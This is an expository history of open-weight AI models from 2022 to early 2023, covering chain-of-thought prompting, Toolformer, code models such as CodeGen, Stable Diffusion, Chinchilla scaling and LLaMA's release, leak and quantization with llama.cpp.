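Step-by-step prompting, usually called chain-of-thought prompting, requires no training at all. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a problem about tennis balls. Roger has five balls and buys two cans of three, so how many does he have? An ordinary few-shot prompt gives just the answer, 11, and then asks a new question. A step-by-step prompt adds the working:

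2 × 3 = 6 new balls, and 5 + 6 = 11

The new question concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys six more. After the ordinary prompt, a model answered 27. After the step-by-step prompt, it copied the method and got the right answer:

23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9

In most of the arithmetic tests, the prompt contained eight solved problems. The reasoning helped only when it came before the answer. When the researchers moved it after the answer, or replaced it with a row of dots, accuracy was about the same as with ordinary prompts. The model apparently had to use the intermediate results it had written down, since writing more tokens was not enough.

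On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that often take several steps, the effect depended heavily on the model. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. LaMDA and UL2 are Google models, and UL2 is the only model in the table whose weights outsiders could download.

| Model | Parameters | Ordinary prompt | Step-by-step prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 family | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
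| GPT-3 family | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 |

One prompt tripled the largest GPT-3 model's score but nearly halved a smaller GPT-3 model's score. Small models wrote fluent but nonsensical reasoning, repeated themselves or never reached an answer. Even the 62-billion-parameter PaLM made mistakes that the largest version avoided. When asked how many six-inch pieces can be cut from four feet of wire, it multiplied four by six and answered 24, while the largest PaLM converted four feet to 48 inches and divided by six.

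Wei and colleagues conclude that step-by-step prompting starts to help at around 100 billion parameters. Their results suggest that size was only part of the explanation, since PaLM gained 20 points with 62 billion parameters and LaMDA gained eight with 137 billion. Instruction tuning may also have contributed to the gain of the largest GPT-3 model in the table, text-davinci-002. The experiments did not include OPT-175B or BLOOM, so they do not show how the method would have worked on an open model of that size.

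Step-by-step prompting sometimes helped weaker models outside mathematics. It raised UL2's accuracy on one multiple-choice test of common sense from 34.2% to 51.4%, but lowered it on another. In arithmetic, it mainly benefited the owners and customers of the strongest models, so it widened the gap between strong and weak models until somebody found another way to teach small models to reason.

Researchers also trained small models on reasoning written by large ones. *Teaching Small Language Models to Reason* (2022) reports that T5 improved at arithmetic, commonsense and symbolic reasoning after fine-tuning on step-by-step answers from PaLM or GPT-3. *Specializing Smaller Language Models towards Multi-Step Reasoning* (2023) used OpenAI's code-davinci-002 as the teacher for Flan-T5. The tuned models gained about ten points in mathematics on average but got worse at BIG-Bench Hard.

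This is a form of imitation. The small model could run on its owner's machine, but training it first required thousands of good solutions from a stronger model, which could be obtained through an API. Alpaca, a chatbot built on LLaMA in March 2023, later used the same idea for everyday requests.

### Toolformer

A calculator can correct a language model's arithmetic, but the model must still work out what to calculate. Wei and colleagues tested this by having a program recalculate every equation in the models' written reasoning. On ASDiv, a set of mostly simpler arithmetic problems, this raised UL2's score from 16.9% to 34.3%. It made no difference to text-davinci-002, which already scored about 71%. On GSM8K, where choosing the right steps is harder, UL2 solved only 6.9% of the problems even with the calculator.

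Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), mostly at Meta, went further in *Toolformer* and trained GPT-J to decide when to use a tool. The resulting model could use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translation program and a separate question-answering system.

Paying people to label suitable places for tool use would have been expensive, so the researchers had GPT-J produce its own training data. First, they showed it a few examples of each tool in use and had it insert possible tool requests into ordinary web text. A sentence saying that 400 of 1,400 people passed a test might get a request to divide 400 by 1,400 just before the percentage. Next, they ran all the requests. They then kept only those whose results made the following words easier to predict, using the rule

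L⁻ − L⁺ ≥ threshold

L measures how badly the model predicts the next five tokens, so a lower value is better. L⁺ is the value when the model is given the request and its result. L⁻ is the lower of two values, one with no request and one with a request but no result, which is included because the request alone could help the prediction. L covers only five tokens and gives the nearest the most weight, so the rule favours requests placed exactly where the model needs the information.

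The rule removed many bad requests. In a sentence about 85 patients, or 23% of a group, GPT-J wrote a request to divide 85 by 23, but the result didn't help it predict the next words. More than a million documents produced only a few thousand useful calculator requests. Finally, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the surviving requests. When the finished model, Toolformer, writes a request, the software pauses the model, runs the tool, inserts the result and lets the model continue.

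The table compares Toolformer with plain GPT-J and the original, untuned GPT-3, all prompted without examples. Only Toolformer had tools. Scores are percentages.

| Test | GPT-J | Toolformer | GPT-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASDiv (arithmetic problems) | 7.5 | 40.4 | 14.0 |
| SVAMP (arithmetic problems) | 5.2 | 29.4 | 10.0 |
| Questions about dates | 3.9 | 27.3 | 0.8 |
| T-REx (completing a factual statement) | 31.9 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
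| Natural Questions | 12.8 | 17.7 | 22.6 |
| TriviaQA | 43.9 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

Toolformer easily beat GPT-3 on tests where a tool could supply the exact answer. T-REx was one of these, because Toolformer nearly always used the question-answering system there, itself a language model trained to answer factual questions. The researchers turned that system off for Natural Questions and TriviaQA, so Toolformer had to search Wikipedia and find the answer in the results. It did better than GPT-J but stayed well behind GPT-3, and on TriviaQA the search closed less than a quarter of the gap between those two models.

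Toolformer's search engine often returned irrelevant passages, and the model could not rephrase a search or look through further results. It could use only one tool per question and could not feed one tool's output into another, so it was suited to problems with one calculation and would have been unable to solve many of those in GSM8K. A better search engine would probably have helped, but a model must also detect that its first search failed before it can rephrase it.

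Toolformer's arithmetic result also looks less impressive next to the commercial models of the time. In Wei and colleagues' tests, text-davinci-002 solved 70.3% of the ASDiv problems with eight examples and no calculator. The set-ups differ, so the 30-point gap to Toolformer is only a rough guide. UL2 scored 34.3% with a calculator, which suggests that simpler methods could get an open model most of the way to Toolformer's score without fine-tuning.

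Toolformer showed that models much too small for step-by-step reasoning could learn to use tools. The researchers repeated the training on four versions of GPT-2, and most tools began to help at about 775 million parameters. GPT-J was well above this size, so volunteers and small companies already had a model that could learn to use tools.

### Who could afford to do this

On tasks with short, checkable answers, instruction tuning and tools could partly make up for a weaker base model. Instruction tuning worked best when the base model had already learned the necessary facts, and tools worked best when a simple program could do the difficult part. Step-by-step prompting on mathematics, by contrast, needed a strong base model or a strong teacher model to imitate.

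Large companies did most of this work. Google made T5, tuned it into Flan-T5 and developed step-by-step prompting, while Meta paid for both OPT and its tuning. BigScience was the main exception, but its T0 relied on Google's T5 and on computing time that Google donated, and training the base model for BLOOMZ had required a public supercomputer. Flan-T5 is therefore good evidence of what a free model could do in 2022, but weak evidence of what trailing actors could have achieved if companies had released nothing.

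The tuning itself was cheap. Meta tuned OPT-175B on 128 processors for 72 hours, or 9,216 processor-hours. Touvron and colleagues estimate that pre-training the model took 809,472, so the tuning needed

9,216 / 809,472 ≈ 1.1%

as much. Applied to Rethink Priorities' estimate of $1.7 million for OPT's final training run, this gives about $19,000. OPT-30B needed 64 processors for 19 hours, or about $2,600 at the same rate. Meta also ran dozens of trials to choose its data and settings, so the full project cost much more, but a group that copied the published method could have skipped most of them.

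A university laboratory could therefore have afforded to tune a downloaded model well before LLaMA. Besides a better base model, it lacked data that taught a model to be a helpful assistant. The available collections came from academic tests, and researchers judged their models on more such tests. Meta did try including conversations as 0.5% of OPT's tuning data, partly to see whether the model would behave more like a chatbot. Scores fell on tasks that required an answer in a fixed format, so Meta left the conversations out.

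## Code and images, where strong open weights came earlier

Before LLaMA, outsiders could not download a general-purpose language model that matched the best commercial ones, so there is no direct record of what they would have built with one. They got competitive weights sooner in two narrower fields, code and images. Salesforce released a model for writing programs in March 2022, and the image generator Stable Diffusion followed in August. ChatGPT came out at the end of November, so it cannot have caused what people built on these models before then.

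### Codex and Copilot

In June 2021 GitHub, a Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, released an assistant called Copilot. As *Grounded Copilot* (2022) describes, Copilot works inside a program editor, where it reads the code and comments before the cursor and suggests the rest of the line or several lines. The programmer presses tab to accept the suggestion or keeps typing to reject it. After a free preview of about a year, GitHub charged most users $10 a month.

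Copilot ran on a version of Codex, a family of OpenAI models. OpenAI made Codex by training GPT-3-type models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on another 100 billion tokens, mostly Python code from GitHub. It offered Codex models through its API but never released the weights.

The extra training had a large effect. Chen and colleagues report that GPT-3 solved none of the HumanEval programming problems, while the largest Codex solved 28.8% at the first attempt. But this was not cheap fine-tuning. It took

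6 × 12 billion × 100 billion = 7.2 × 10^21 operations

or about half as much compute as EleutherAI had used for the whole of GPT-J. To their surprise, Chen and colleagues also found that starting from GPT-3 gave no better final result than training on code from scratch, though the model learned faster. They suggest that the code dataset was so large that the earlier training no longer mattered. A strong base model is more valuable to someone who can afford only a little further training.

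Codex was much worse at long requests. When Chen and colleagues asked it for code that chained simple operations on a piece of text, each additional step cut the success rate by a factor of two to three. Copilot's short suggestions, which a programmer could check at a glance, avoided much of this problem.

### Open models on HumanEval

The table gives the percentage of HumanEval problems that each model solved in one attempt and within 100 attempts. OpenAI sold access to the last three models, and their dates are when researchers had published scores for them.

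| Model | Parameters | Date | One attempt | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | March 2021 | 6.4 | 21.4 |
| GPT-J | 6 billion | June 2021 | 11.6 | 27.7 |
| Codex, research version | 12 billion | July 2021 | 28.8 | 72.3 |
| PolyCoder | 2.7 billion | February 2022 | 5.6 | 17.7 |
| CodeGen-Multi | 16.1 billion | March 2022 | 18.3 | 50.8 |
| CodeGen-Mono | 6.1 billion | March 2022 | 26.1 | 65.8 |
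| CodeGen-Mono | 16.1 billion | March 2022 | 29.3 | 75.0 |
| code-cushman-001 | undisclosed | July 2022 | 33.5 | 77.4 |
| code-davinci-001 | undisclosed | July 2022 | 39.0 | 84.1 |
| code-davinci-002 | undisclosed | July 2022 | 47.0 | 92.1 |

GPT-J did better than GPT-3 because about 8% of its training text was code from GitHub. Other outsiders tried to build a model specifically for coding. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Code* (2023) mentions GPT-Code-Clippy, an attempt by the group CodedotAI to replicate Copilot.

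PolyCoder is a good example of what a university laboratory could do alone. Xu, Alon and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models of Code*, describe training it at Carnegie Mellon University on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The run took about six weeks and covered 39 billion tokens in 12 programming languages. The team could afford fewer than half of the planned training steps, and the model was still improving when they stopped. It used

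6 × 2.7 billion × 39 billion ≈ 6.3 × 10^20 operations

or less than a tenth of what EleutherAI had spent on the equally large GPT-Neo, which beat it. PolyCoder had also read less Python than GPT-Neo, and Xu and colleagues think that ordinary text, especially technical discussion, may help a model to write code.

PolyCoder beat Codex at predicting code in the language C. Its perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better, was 2.33, compared with 2.55 for code-davinci-001. GPT-NeoX-20B also beat Codex in C, with 2.37, but Codex beat every open model in the other 11 languages. Xu and colleagues could not rule out that Codex had been trained on some of the test files. Low perplexity also does not guarantee that a model will write working programs.

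Salesforce had far more computing power. In *CodeGen*, Nijkamp, Pang and colleagues (2022) trained models of four sizes on Google's specialised chips, first on the Pile, then on code in six languages and finally on Python alone. The largest model's score rose from 14.2% after the first stage to 18.3% after the second (CodeGen-Multi) and 29.3% after the third (CodeGen-Mono). The training text again made up for a smaller model size. CodeGen-Mono solved 26.1% of the problems with 6.1 billion parameters, while BLOOM solved 15.5% with 176 billion.

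CodeGen-Mono therefore matched Codex about eight months after OpenAI described it, whereas outsiders waited at least 23 months for a model that matched GPT-3. But this comparison uses the Codex research model of July 2021. Copilot used a separate production version, so these scores don't measure Copilot. By July 2022, OpenAI's customers could use code-davinci-002, which scored almost 18 points higher than CodeGen-Mono.

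Nijkamp and colleagues also wrote 115 problems in which a user asks for a program step by step. The largest CodeGen-Mono passed 47.3% of the tests, and the three models rented from OpenAI passed between 55% and 60%. When CodeGen-Mono was given all the steps at once, it passed 38.7%, so a user could close part of the gap with OpenAI's models by splitting a request into steps.

### What people built on CodeGen

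Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, introduced FauxPilot in August 2022. He made it for people who could not or did not want to send their code to another company, according to NYU's *FauxPilot*. The program downloaded a CodeGen model, ran it on the user's machine and accepted requests in the format of OpenAI's API. Programmers could redirect GitHub's Copilot extension to FauxPilot by changing a few settings.

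According to FauxPilot's instructions, the smallest model needed 2 GB of graphics memory and the largest 32 GB. The default, the 6-billion-parameter CodeGen-Multi, needed 13 GB, which could be split across two gaming cards. It solved 18.2% of HumanEval problems, much less than ordinary users would expect from the headline comparison with Codex. Those who wrote only in Python could use the Mono version, which solved 26.1% with the same memory.

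There is little evidence of how well FauxPilot worked in everyday use. Dolan-Gavitt warned in its instructions that much was probably "subtly broken", and some of the probabilities the server returned were fake. In a Lemmy thread, a user complained that a separate extension made for FauxPilot didn't cancel old requests when the programmer kept typing, so they piled up. A company with a few engineers could have fixed these faults, which were in the software around the model.

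Replit, which runs a programming website, built its assistant, Ghostwriter, on CodeGen. Replit describes delay as a particular problem, because a suggestion is useless if the programmer has already typed past it. LogRocket reports that Replit trained a one-billion-parameter model to imitate the two-billion-parameter CodeGen, and launched Ghostwriter as a paid service on 31 October 2022.

Codeium, a competitor, later scored Copilot 22 out of 30 and Ghostwriter 17 on a combination of quality, speed, price and availability. It gave itself 27, so its scores may be biased, but it had no obvious reason to favour one rival over the other. It described Ghostwriter's quality as decent and Copilot's as high on complex tasks.

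A weaker model than the best available may have been enough for short code completions. *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* (2024) cites a study in which Meta's programmers accepted about 22% of suggestions from an internal assistant based on InCoder, a code model that Meta had released. Studies of Copilot found acceptance rates of roughly 20% to 30%. The users, languages and lengths of suggestions differed, so these figures don't show that the tools were equally good.

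Open weights had a clearer advantage in specialised work, where fine-tuning a fairly strong model on a small, relevant dataset could be enough to beat a better general model. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Automated Verilog RTL Code Generation*, Thakur, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned CodeGen on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. They collected about 50,000 files from GitHub and tuned the 16-billion-parameter model on three A100 processors for six days. Those 432 processor-hours would cost about $900 at the hourly rate implied by Rethink Priorities' estimate for OPT. The tuned model's share of programs that worked correctly was 6.5 percentage points higher than that of code-davinci-002, the strongest Codex model. However, the test had only 17 problems, which the researchers chose themselves.

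The response to CodeGen was useful but modest. Copilot was cheap and usually better, so programmers who did not mind sending code to Microsoft had little reason to set up a CodeGen server. CodeGen became easier to run after LLaMA appeared. In 2023 TurboPilot used software written for LLaMA to run the 6-billion-parameter CodeGen, whose weights were by then a year old, in 4 GB of RAM, though slowly.

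### Image generators made from downloadable parts

OpenAI announced two image models, DALL-E and CLIP, in January 2021. DALL-E, with 12 billion parameters, generated images from written descriptions, and OpenAI kept it private. CLIP scored how well an image matched a description. OpenAI released weights for CLIP, and hobbyists soon realised they could use its scores to guide a weaker image generator.

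Ryan Murdock combined CLIP with an older image generator in the same month, and Katherine Crowson's version, which used a generator called VQGAN from Heidelberg University, spread widely that spring. The user types a description, and the program begins with a random list of numbers z, which the generator G turns into a picture. CLIP scores the picture, and the program works out how to change each number to raise the score:

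new z = z + step size × gradient of score(G(z), description)

It repeats this several hundred times, which took minutes on a processor available free through Google's Colab website. Neither model needs any further training. The results were often striking but dreamlike, with objects melting into each other, because CLIP's scores reflected whether the right objects were present more reliably than how they were arranged. Users found that adding the name of a video-game graphics program to the description made the pictures look more polished.

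These hobbyists were better off than those working with text because they had CLIP, a leading model of its kind, though they lacked a strong image generator.

Boris Dayma and several collaborators trained an image generator, DALL-E mini, at a Hugging Face community event in July 2021. It had 0.4 billion parameters, about a thirtieth of DALL-E's. Training took three days on a small group of Google chips and used about 15 million captioned pictures. The model's pictures were blurry, and faces were badly distorted. A larger version became very popular in June 2022, when people used it to illustrate absurd jokes, and the project changed its name to Craiyon at OpenAI's request.

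OpenAI had already announced DALL-E 2 on 6 April 2022. Its pictures were far more realistic, but only selected users could try it at first. In July OpenAI began inviting a million people from the waiting list and selling extra pictures at about 3 cents each. It opened the service to everyone on 28 September, but developers could not build products on DALL-E 2 until OpenAI offered an API in November. OpenAI blocked sexual, violent and political images and never let users retrain the model.

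### Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion's weights became public on 22 August 2022. Researchers at LMU Munich and the company Runway had developed the method, the start-up Stability AI had provided the computing, and the non-profit LAION had collected the training images from the web. The licence allowed commercial use but, like BLOOM's, prohibited certain harmful uses.

A diffusion model learns to remove random noise from pictures. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and cleans it up in steps, guided by the description. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the picture, which makes it much cheaper. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels contains

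512 × 512 × 3 = 786,432 numbers

while the compressed version has

64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 numbers

or one forty-eighth as many. A separate network turns the result back into a full picture. The part that reads the description came from OpenAI's CLIP, so this open model too depended on weights that a leading company had chosen to release.

The developers reported that training took 150,000 A100 hours. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, put the cost at $600,000 at market prices, or $4 an hour. At the lower rate implied by Rethink Priorities' estimate for OPT, the cost would have been about $315,000. The whole model had about 1.1 billion parameters and took up roughly 2 GB at two bytes per parameter. At release it needed up to 10 GB of graphics card memory. Many gamers owned cards with that much, and volunteers soon got the model working with 4 GB.

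Developers started building on it immediately. The table lists some of the results.

| Date | Development | What it added |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2022 | AUTOMATIC1111's web interface | Free control panel for running the model at home |
| September 2022 | DreamBooth for Stable Diffusion | Pictures of a particular person, pet or object |
| September 2022 | Waifu Diffusion | Version fine-tuned on anime drawings |
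| September 2022 | DiffusionBee | Simple application for Apple computers |
| October 2022 | NovelAI's image generator | Paid anime service, based on a fine-tuned version |
| November 2022 | Lensa's "Magic Avatars" | Paid portraits made from a user's photographs |
| December 2022 | LoRA for Stable Diffusion | Small add-on files for new styles and subjects |

Google published DreamBooth on 25 August as a method for its private model Imagen. The user supplies three to five photographs of a dog, for example, and training ties that dog to a rare word. The training also includes the model's own pictures of other dogs, so that it can still produce dogs in general. Google did not release Imagen or its code, but an outside programmer, Xavier Xiao, adapted the method to Stable Diffusion within weeks. The first versions needed an expensive processor, but by October others had reduced the memory use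 enough to run on Colab's free machines.

LoRA, which Microsoft researchers had invented for language models in 2021, made the results easier to share. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to some of the model's tables of numbers. For a table with 768 rows and 768 columns, ordinary fine-tuning adjusts 589,824 numbers. LoRA can build the correction by multiplying two narrow tables, 768 by 4 and 4 by 768, which together hold only 6,144 numbers. Users could then exchange files of a few megabytes instead of a whole model.

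Once other people had the weights, the developers also could no longer control how the model was used. Copies of a research version had reached 4chan before the official release. The public software included a filter for sexual images, but anyone could switch it off by editing the code, and people used the model to make pornography, including images of real people. In October, someone stole the files for NovelAI's own version and published them within days of its launch.

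Stable Diffusion was not clearly better than DALL-E 2, but it was good enough that cheap fine-tuning could produce images people wanted and could not get from OpenAI. In a 2023 evaluation by Stanford researchers, human raters judged that DALL-E 2's pictures matched their descriptions best, with some fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion close behind.

### Publicity and cost

Stable Diffusion came out 100 days before ChatGPT. Most of the developments in the table happened before ChatGPT's release, so outside developers can build a lot in a short time without its publicity. This makes it more plausible that LLaMA's weights also contributed to what outsiders built in 2023, separately from that publicity.

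Publicity may partly explain why people made so many fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion. DALL-E 2 had shown people what image generators could do, and millions had played with DALL-E mini, so the public was already excited when Stable Diffusion arrived. But DALL-E mini had open weights and enormous publicity in June 2022 without attracting a comparable wave of fine-tuned versions. Developers had only about ten weeks between its rise in popularity and Stable Diffusion's release, though its poor pictures also gave them little to build on. DALL-E 2 customers couldn't have used DreamBooth however much publicity the model received, because DreamBooth has to change the weights.

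All this was easier with images than with text. As with NovelAI's stories, users could discard failures, and a strange detail rarely mattered. Stable Diffusion was also small enough to run on a home computer, unlike a model of GPT-3's size. CodeGen was in between. Its best version needed 32 GB of memory, which may be another reason hobbyists did less with it.

Just as important, a strong image model took much less computing to train than a strong language model. GPT-NeoX-20B used about 176,000 A100-hours, slightly more than Stable Diffusion, but it was well behind GPT-3, while Stable Diffusion was near the frontier for images. One willing sponsor could therefore give the public a strong image model in 2022, but a strong language model would have required a much larger budget or a better training method.

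## LLaMA and the models built on it in spring 2023

By early 2023 Meta had both the budget and the method, and on 24 February it announced LLaMA, a family of four base models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on most standard tests with about a thirteenth of the parameters. Over the next ten weeks, people outside Meta ran LLaMA on laptops and phones and turned it into chatbots for a few hundred dollars each.

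### The Chinchilla result

Much of the method came from DeepMind, Google's sister company. Until 2022, developers with more computing power mostly used it to add parameters. GPT-3, Jurassic-1 and DeepMind's Gopher had between 175 and 280 billion parameters, but each was trained on about 300 billion tokens. This followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, whose results implied that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text.

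Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, checked this advice by training more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best balance in three ways. First, they trained models of each size for several different lengths of time and looked up which run had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and spent each on models of different sizes. A model that is too small cannot learn enough from the text, and one that is too large uses up the budget before it has seen enough text, so the best size lies in between. Third, they fitted a formula to all the results:

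loss = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because no model can predict text exactly. The second term is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by having too little text.

All three methods gave nearly the same answer, which was that parameters and tokens should grow in roughly equal proportion. Ten times the compute should therefore buy about 3.2 times as many of each. In practice this means about 20 tokens per parameter, so that

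compute = 6 × N × 20N = 120 × N²

By this rule, GPT-3's compute would have been best spent on a model with about 51 billion parameters and a trillion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues trace part of the earlier mistake to the learning rate, which developers lower gradually during a run. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length. Results taken partway through a run, before the learning rate had finished falling, made short training look less effective than it was.

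To test the rule, DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%, and did better in 51 of the 57 subjects. The comparison is imperfect because DeepMind also slightly changed the training algorithm and the mix of text, and it could afford to train only two models of this size. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, found the error margins reported for the formula implausibly narrow, but its corrected formula still supported increasing model size and training text in equal proportion.

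DeepMind kept Chinchilla private but published the rule, so any developer with enough computing power could use it.

### Small models trained for longer

The 20-to-1 ratio gives the best model for a fixed training budget, but that budget doesn't include the cost of running the model. Generating one token takes about two operations per parameter, so GPT-3 needs about 350 billion operations per token and LLaMA-13B about 26 billion. A developer who expects heavy use, or whose users have small computers, can lower the running cost by training a smaller model on well over 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this deliberate overtraining.

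Touvron and colleagues trained the smaller LLaMA models on far more text than DeepMind's rule called for. Under that rule, a 10-billion-parameter model needs about 200 billion tokens, but Meta found that its 7-billion-parameter model was still improving after a trillion. The table compares LLaMA with earlier models.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (operations) | MMLU (%) |
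| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 43.9 |
| OPT-175B | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.15 × 10^23 | 34.2 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | 472 billion | 24 | 5.7 × 10^22 | 33.6 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 67.6 |
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1 trillion | 149 | 4.0 × 10^22 | 35.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 1 trillion | 77 | 7.8 × 10^22 | 46.9 |
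| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 43 | 2.7 × 10^23 | 57.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 21 | 5.5 × 10^23 | 63.4 |

Meta trained the two smaller LLaMA models on far more tokens per parameter than DeepMind had recommended, and the largest on close to the recommended number. LLaMA-33B used slightly less training compute than GPT-3 and scored 14 points higher on the MMLU benchmark.

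Meta trained LLaMA only on text that outsiders could also obtain. About 82% came from the web. For most of this web text, Meta removed duplicate lines and non-English pages, then trained a classifier to recognize pages like those cited in Wikipedia articles and discarded the rest. The other 18% was program code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Training used most of the text about once, and the books and Wikipedia about twice.

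LLaMA-13B beat GPT-3 on five of the seven common-sense tests that both were scored on. It also beat GPT-3 on Natural Questions, scoring 31.9% to GPT-3's 29.9% with 64 examples in the prompt. LLaMA was weaker at programming. LLaMA-13B solved 15.8% of the HumanEval problems and LLaMA-65B 23.7%, while Salesforce's CodeGen-Mono, which anyone had been able to download for almost a year, solved 29.3%. Touvron and colleagues suspect that LLaMA-65B trailed Chinchilla on MMLU because Meta had only 177 GB of books and papers, while the private models had up to 2 TB.

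### Compute, data and method

LLaMA-13B's training compute was

6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion = 7.8 × 10^22 operations

Training LLaMA-13B took a quarter of the compute used for GPT-3 and only 37% more than GPT-NeoX-20B. Yet LLaMA-13B scored three points higher than GPT-3 on MMLU and 13 points higher than GPT-NeoX-20B. The 13-point gap is an underestimate, because GPT-NeoX-20B's score of 33.6% comes from EleutherAI's scoring method, which favours weak models. By the original method, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 26.2%, about 21 points below LLaMA-13B.

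A better balance between parameters and tokens helps to explain how LLaMA-13B overtook GPT-3, but it cannot explain the gap with GPT-NeoX-20B. For LLaMA-13B's compute, DeepMind's rule recommends

N = √(7.8 × 10^22 / 120) ≈ 25 billion parameters

and about 510 billion tokens. That is close to what EleutherAI had trained, with 20 billion parameters and 472 billion tokens. By the standard of training efficiency, EleutherAI's balance was better than Meta's. The main causes of the gap must therefore lie elsewhere, probably in the training text and settings.

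Training text and model settings are both plausible reasons for LLaMA's advantage over GPT-NeoX-20B. Meta trained on more than twice as much text as EleutherAI and filtered its web pages for quality, which it had not done for OPT. EleutherAI had copied most of its settings from GPT-3's paper because it lacked the means to test alternatives. LLaMA combined GPT-NeoX-20B's rotary position embeddings with two improvements from other models. Nobody trained a model with Meta's text and EleutherAI's settings, or the reverse, so it is unknown how much each contributed.

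MMLU probably also exaggerates the difference, because a modest improvement can raise a model's score sharply once the model can match answers to letters.

LLaMA-13B also took about a sixth of the processor time of OPT-175B. Touvron and colleagues list 135,168 processor-hours for LLaMA-13B and 809,472 for OPT-175B. LLaMA-13B needed about a quarter as many operations, and each processor ran about 1.5 times as fast, averaging about 160 trillion useful operations a second compared with 108 trillion for OPT-175B. The 809,472 figure is an estimate that assumes 34 days of training on 992 processors.

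On the 96 processors that CoreWeave had lent EleutherAI, LLaMA-13B would have taken

135,168 / 96 = 1,408 hours, or 59 days

if they had run at Meta's speed. GPT-NeoX-20B had taken 76 days. A volunteer group with one generous donor therefore had almost enough hardware in early 2022 to train a model better than GPT-3. It lacked the method, the prepared text and the faster software.

Developing the LLaMA family cost much more than training one of its models. At the hourly rate implied by Rethink Priorities' estimate for OPT, the final training run of LLaMA-13B would have cost about $280,000. Meta estimates that it used 2,048 processors for about five months to develop the whole family, or roughly 7.4 million processor-hours, which would have cost about $15 million at the same rate. The final runs of the four models account for only about a quarter of those hours.

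### The release and the leak

Meta released LLaMA under a non-commercial research licence. *Introducing LLaMA* (2023) gives preventing misuse as a reason for the restrictions and says Meta would consider applications case by case from researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry laboratories. Meta had distributed OPT-175B on similar terms nine months earlier, but it had attracted far less interest from hobbyists, few of whom could have run it.

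The restriction lasted a week, until someone posted a link on 4chan on 3 March to a copy of LLaMA on BitTorrent, which lets users download files from each other's computers. That day someone proposed adding the link to Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, supposedly to save the company bandwidth. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called it the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

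Meta's lawyers could act only against websites. On 6 March Meta asked Hugging Face to remove copies of the weights, and Hugging Face did so. On 20 March Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program that downloaded LLaMA from another site, and GitHub took the program down the next day. Neither removal affected copies already on private computers. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research despite the leak.

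Some of the work that followed did not depend on the leak. Stanford researchers, for example, treated Meta's licence as binding and asked for its permission before publishing their modified weights. The leak mattered more to hobbyists, who had no research post to cite when applying for access, and to programmers who wanted many people to be able to use their software.

### Running LLaMA on a laptop

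LLaMA-13B takes 26 GB at two bytes per parameter, which is more than most gaming cards can hold. On 10 March Georgi Gerganov, a programmer in Sofia, released llama.cpp, a program that runs LLaMA on a computer's ordinary processor and stores each weight in about four bits, or half a byte. The sum for 13 billion parameters is

13 billion × 2 bytes = 26 GB

13 billion × 0.5 bytes = 6.5 GB

Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the program divides the weights into small blocks and stores a separate scale for each. One unusually large weight then makes the rounding coarser only within its own block. In the format the project used by June 2023, the scales raised the average to 4.5 bits per weight and the total to about 7.3 GB.

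Rounding did surprisingly little harm. llama.cpp's *Inference of LLaMA model in pure C/C++* gives LLaMA-13B's perplexity on Wikipedia articles (lower is better) as 5.25 before rounding and 5.39 afterwards. The unrounded LLaMA-7B had a perplexity of 5.91 and needed almost twice as much memory as the rounded 13B model. For a fixed amount of memory, a larger rounded model was therefore better than a smaller unrounded one. The rounded LLaMA-13B generated about 14 tokens a second on a MacBook, while volunteers sharing BLOOM through Petals had got about one.

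Simon Willison ran LLaMA-7B on his laptop one evening and LLaMA-13B the next morning. In *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023), he writes that dozens of earlier open models had not excited him in the same way because none was at once easy to run at home, open enough to modify and about as useful as GPT-3. He had expected to wait several more years for a model that was all three.

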